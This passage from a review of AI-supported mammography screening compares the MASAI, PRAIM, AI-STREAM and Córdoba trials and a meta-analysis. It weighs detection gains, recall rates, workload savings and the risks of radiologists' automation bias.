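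The radiologists often overruled the AI. Of the first 490 women it flagged as highest risk, they recalled only 189, despite their instructions, and 136 of those had cancer. Lång and colleagues took the unchanged rate of false alarms as a sign that automation bias had done no harm. That rate is good evidence about false marks, but in the reader experiments missing marks and low scores were the larger danger. Interval cancers, which are a better test of that danger, were no more common with AI support, although the total can't show whether low scores caused some misses while marks prevented others.

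The measured benefit of AI support also depends on the control group. In the Dutch comparison where a third reader settled disagreements, blinding the second radiologist raised sensitivity by about three percentage points. If the effect were the same in Sweden, blinding the second radiologist in MASAI's control group would have closed a little under half of the sensitivity gap with the AI-supported group. No randomised trial has compared MASAI's arrangement with two blinded radiologists.

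### What MASAI cannot separate

In the AI group, the software determined how many people read each mammogram, marked suspicious areas and showed the radiologists the risk score. Any of these differences from the control group could have contributed to the result.

Sorting explains the saving in work. Lång and colleagues estimate that one radiologist would need 4.6 months less to read the first 40,000 mammograms with AI than without it. Sorting only removes readings, so it's harder to see how it alone could have helped radiologists find more cancers, but it might have done so indirectly. A radiologist who knows that nobody else will read a mammogram may take more care, as the nurses in Westbrook's simulation seem to have done when they checked alone.

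The AI marks could have drawn attention to cancers that radiologists would have overlooked. They were available for examinations with scores of 8 to 10, which included 238 of the first 244 cancers found. But not all of those detections can be attributed to the marks, since the radiologists had already looked at the images without them.

The third possibility is that the scores changed what radiologists were willing to recall, as they were meant to. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias", meaning that radiologists should miss fewer cancers when they know a mammogram is high-risk and raise fewer false alarms when they know it is low-risk.

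Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow that is ten times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. Using the cancer rates in the first table, the chance that this woman has cancer is:

- 0.2% if her score is between 1 and 7.
- 4.5% if her score is 8 or 9.
- 44% if her score is 10.

Recalling the last woman and clearing the first would make sense, even though their shadows look the same. But this calculation assumes that the shadow gives information the score doesn't. If the AI scored the mammogram 10 because of that shadow, the radiologist has counted the same evidence twice, and 44% is too high. If the AI overlooked the shadow, 0.2% may be far too low, and the radiologist would clear a woman whom an independent reader would have recalled.

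A new trial could separate these effects by giving some radiologists only the scores and others only the marks. An easier step would be to run the software on the control group's mammograms, which nobody did during the trial. Researchers could then compare what radiologists found with and without AI support in mammograms that had the same score.

The effect may also have grown during the trial. AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than double reading among the first 80,000 women. Subtracting those counts from the final ones gives 94 cancers against 59 among the remaining 26,000 or so women, about 57% more per woman screened. The change could easily be chance, but Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the AI and perhaps coming to trust it more. More trust would help as long as the AI is right, but Lång and colleagues warn that it could turn into over-reliance.

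The trial used one AI system, one make of X-ray machine and one round of screening, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. In *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer* (Hall, 2026), Amy Patel, one of three American radiologists interviewed, questioned whether the results would carry over to less experienced readers or to single reading in the United States. The trial's findings have some support from elsewhere in Europe. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI-assisted reading in Denmark raised detection from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women and cut recalls by about a fifth.

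### An alert that waits for the radiologist's decision

PRAIM, a German study, tested a way of showing AI output that leaves more of the first reading independent. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 463,094 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of them did. For 59% of that group, only one did, so the other radiologist read the mammogram independently of the AI.

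The viewing software put a "normal" tag on the roughly 57% of mammograms that the AI rated least suspicious, and radiologists could see the tag in their list of cases before reading them. For the 1.5% rated most suspicious, the software showed nothing unless the radiologist called the mammogram normal. It then displayed an alert with the suspicious area outlined, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

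The alert follows CAD's original rule that the software may add a suspicion but never remove one. Radiologists who already suspect cancer do not see the alert, so it cannot lead them to decide against a recall.

| Stage, among 260,739 women in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| Mammograms suspicious enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Alerts shown, because a radiologist had chosen "normal" | 2,233 |
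| Alerts accepted | 1,077 |
| Women recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancers found | 204 |

About one in 11 of the German alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. The Swedish, German and Hungarian studies that used AI as a separate reader found about one cancer per 100 mammograms that only the AI had flagged. The alert's yield was probably higher partly because its threshold was stricter and partly because it needed only one radiologist to have cleared the woman, while in the other studies both had.

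The other radiologist may have flagged some of the 204 cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues go too far in writing that all of them would otherwise have been missed. If second readers would have caught a third, as in Coolen's study, the alert added about 136 detections, which is still a large number for 2,233 interruptions. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts the radiologists rejected had cancer.

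Unlike the alert, the "normal" tag could make radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Among mammograms that the AI considered normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in the AI group and 25 in the smaller control group, or 0.13 and 0.23 per 1,000. The difference is borderline statistically significant, and radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of these women (1.2% compared with 1.1%), which carelessness alone wouldn't explain. Even if the tag caused the whole difference, it led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, far fewer than the alert helped them find.

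### Radiologists who chose when to use the AI

PRAIM did not assign mammograms to the two groups at random, which is its main weakness. Some radiologists read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched for practical reasons, such as the AI viewer's lack of a zoom function at first. This left the control group with more of the suspicious cases, and the researchers changed their analysis plan when they found out.

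The correction compares mammograms that had the same tag status and were read by the same set of radiologists. It gives the most weight to radiologists who often read both with and without AI.

| Measure | AI, uncorrected | Control, uncorrected | AI, corrected | Control, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
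| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The correction more than doubles the gain in cancers found, to 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and reverses the result for recalls. The method passed the researchers' tests on simulated data and on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect. However, it treats all untagged mammograms alike, although 3.7% of them in the AI group were suspicious enough for an alert, compared with 3.3% in the control group, so a small bias in favour of AI may remain. The finding that AI support increased detection is fairly secure because it appears before and after the correction, but the claim that it did so without more recalls depends on the correction.

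More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, whose detection rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be chance. PRAIM has no results on interval cancers yet, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern here than in MASAI.

### A single reader in South Korea

When only one radiologist reads each mammogram, the AI's output can't lead two readers to miss the same cancer. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*, Chang, Ryu and colleagues studied this arrangement among 24,543 women at six South Korean teaching hospitals. A breast specialist read each mammogram and recorded an answer, which the software locked before the AI's score and marks appeared. The specialist then recorded a final decision. General radiologists followed the same steps in a separate simulation that did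 not affect the women's care.

| Reader | Cancers found | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist, before seeing the AI | 123 | 4.48% |
| Specialist, after seeing the AI | 140 | 4.53% |
| General radiologist, before seeing the AI | 95 | 6.31% |
| General radiologist, after seeing the AI | 120 | 6.89% |
| AI alone | 128 | 6.25% |

The specialists found 17 more cancers with only 13 more recalls, so they must have withdrawn at least four earlier recalls after seeing the AI's output.

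This design shows gains more readily than losses. Only the final decision determined whether a woman had further tests, so if a specialist withdrew a correct recall, the cancer would usually have gone undiagnosed and would not have been counted in the results. As in the older CAD studies, the specialists may also have taken less care over their first answer because they knew they would then see the AI's. Chang and colleagues plan to count interval cancers using South Korea's national cancer register.

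General radiologists gained more from the AI than specialists did, but even with its help they recalled significantly more women than the AI did alone. They also found slightly fewer cancers, though that difference could be due to chance. The specialists did better than the AI on recalls, partly because they could compare the images with earlier mammograms. Hospitals with inexperienced readers therefore have the most to gain from showing them the output, but those readers are also less able to tell when the AI is wrong.

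### Mammograms that nobody reads

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, went further by testing an AI-supported strategy that cleared low-risk mammograms without a human reading. The AI system, the same version that MASAI used, classed nearly two-thirds of mammograms as low-risk. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the trial included 31,301 women and compared this strategy with blinded double reading, a stricter standard than MASAI's.

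The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer detected. The increase in detection came entirely from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast, both rates stayed about the same.

This strategy has no double check for low-risk mammograms, because no human reads them. The other studies give an idea of what a human reading would add. In MASAI, radiologists found one cancer for about every 5,000 mammograms scored 1 to 7. At the 50 mammograms an hour that Lång and colleagues assumed, that is about 100 hours of work per cancer. In PRAIM, clearing every mammogram that the AI classified as normal would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group and avoided 1,905 recalls.

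Those figures are a good reason to leave such mammograms unread, but they count only cancers that a radiologist found. Cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed appear later, either between screens (interval cancers) or at the next one. If a new X-ray machine makes the AI less accurate and nobody reads low-risk mammograms, the first sign may be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later. A programme could guard against this by having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared mammograms, though the sample would have to be large because only one in 5,000 shows a cancer.

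### Second reader, sorter or visible prompt

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis by Sossavi, Roy and Molière, compared the three uses of AI across 13 studies and just over a million examinations. A ratio above 1 means the programme with AI found more cancers, or recalled more women, than the one without.

| Use of AI | Studies | Cancers found, ratio (95% interval) | Recalls, ratio (95% interval) | Effect on work |
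|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate second reader | 6 | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | Up to half as many first readings, but often many more arbitrations |
| Sorter | 5 | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) | 19% to 70% fewer readings |
| Prompt visible during reading | 2 | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) | No fewer readings |

Sossavi and colleagues conclude that sorting is the most dependable way to save work, while replacing the second reader may just move the work to the arbitrators. Arbitrations quadrupled in one Australian simulation. The meta-analysis reports a 21% fall in arbitrations in the Stockholm trial, but the trial's own counts show a 21% rise, which strengthens the case that replacing the second reader gives arbitrators more work.

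The table does not reliably show which use of AI finds the most cancers. Nine of the 13 studies were simulations on old mammograms. A simulation can show which readings a programme could skip, but not how a radiologist would have behaved after seeing a score. It also cannot fully measure the benefit of the AI flagging women who were not recalled at the time, because those women had no further tests. The sorting studies agree closely partly because their designers chose thresholds that would keep detection at its old level.

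The two studies of visible prompts, one in Spain and one in the United States, compared ordinary clinics before and after they introduced the AI. Their result is the most favourable in the table but the least certain.

The literature search ended in January 2024, so the meta-analysis pools only MASAI's interim results and leaves out PRAIM, AI-STREAM and the Córdoba trial. A newer review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pools MASAI with AI-STREAM and the Stockholm trial and reports a ratio of 1.13 for cancers found (interval 0.83 to 1.55). It advises against using that figure because the three trials had different research questions.

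MASAI also fits more than one row of the table. Sossavi and colleagues count it as a sorting study, and its detection ratio of 1.20 is the highest of the five. But its radiologists also saw the AI's scores and marks, and the simulated sorting studies could not test the effect of showing them. If seeing this output helped the radiologists find the extra cancers, MASAI's result belongs at least partly in the last row, and the case for showing radiologists the AI's answer is stronger than it appears from the table.
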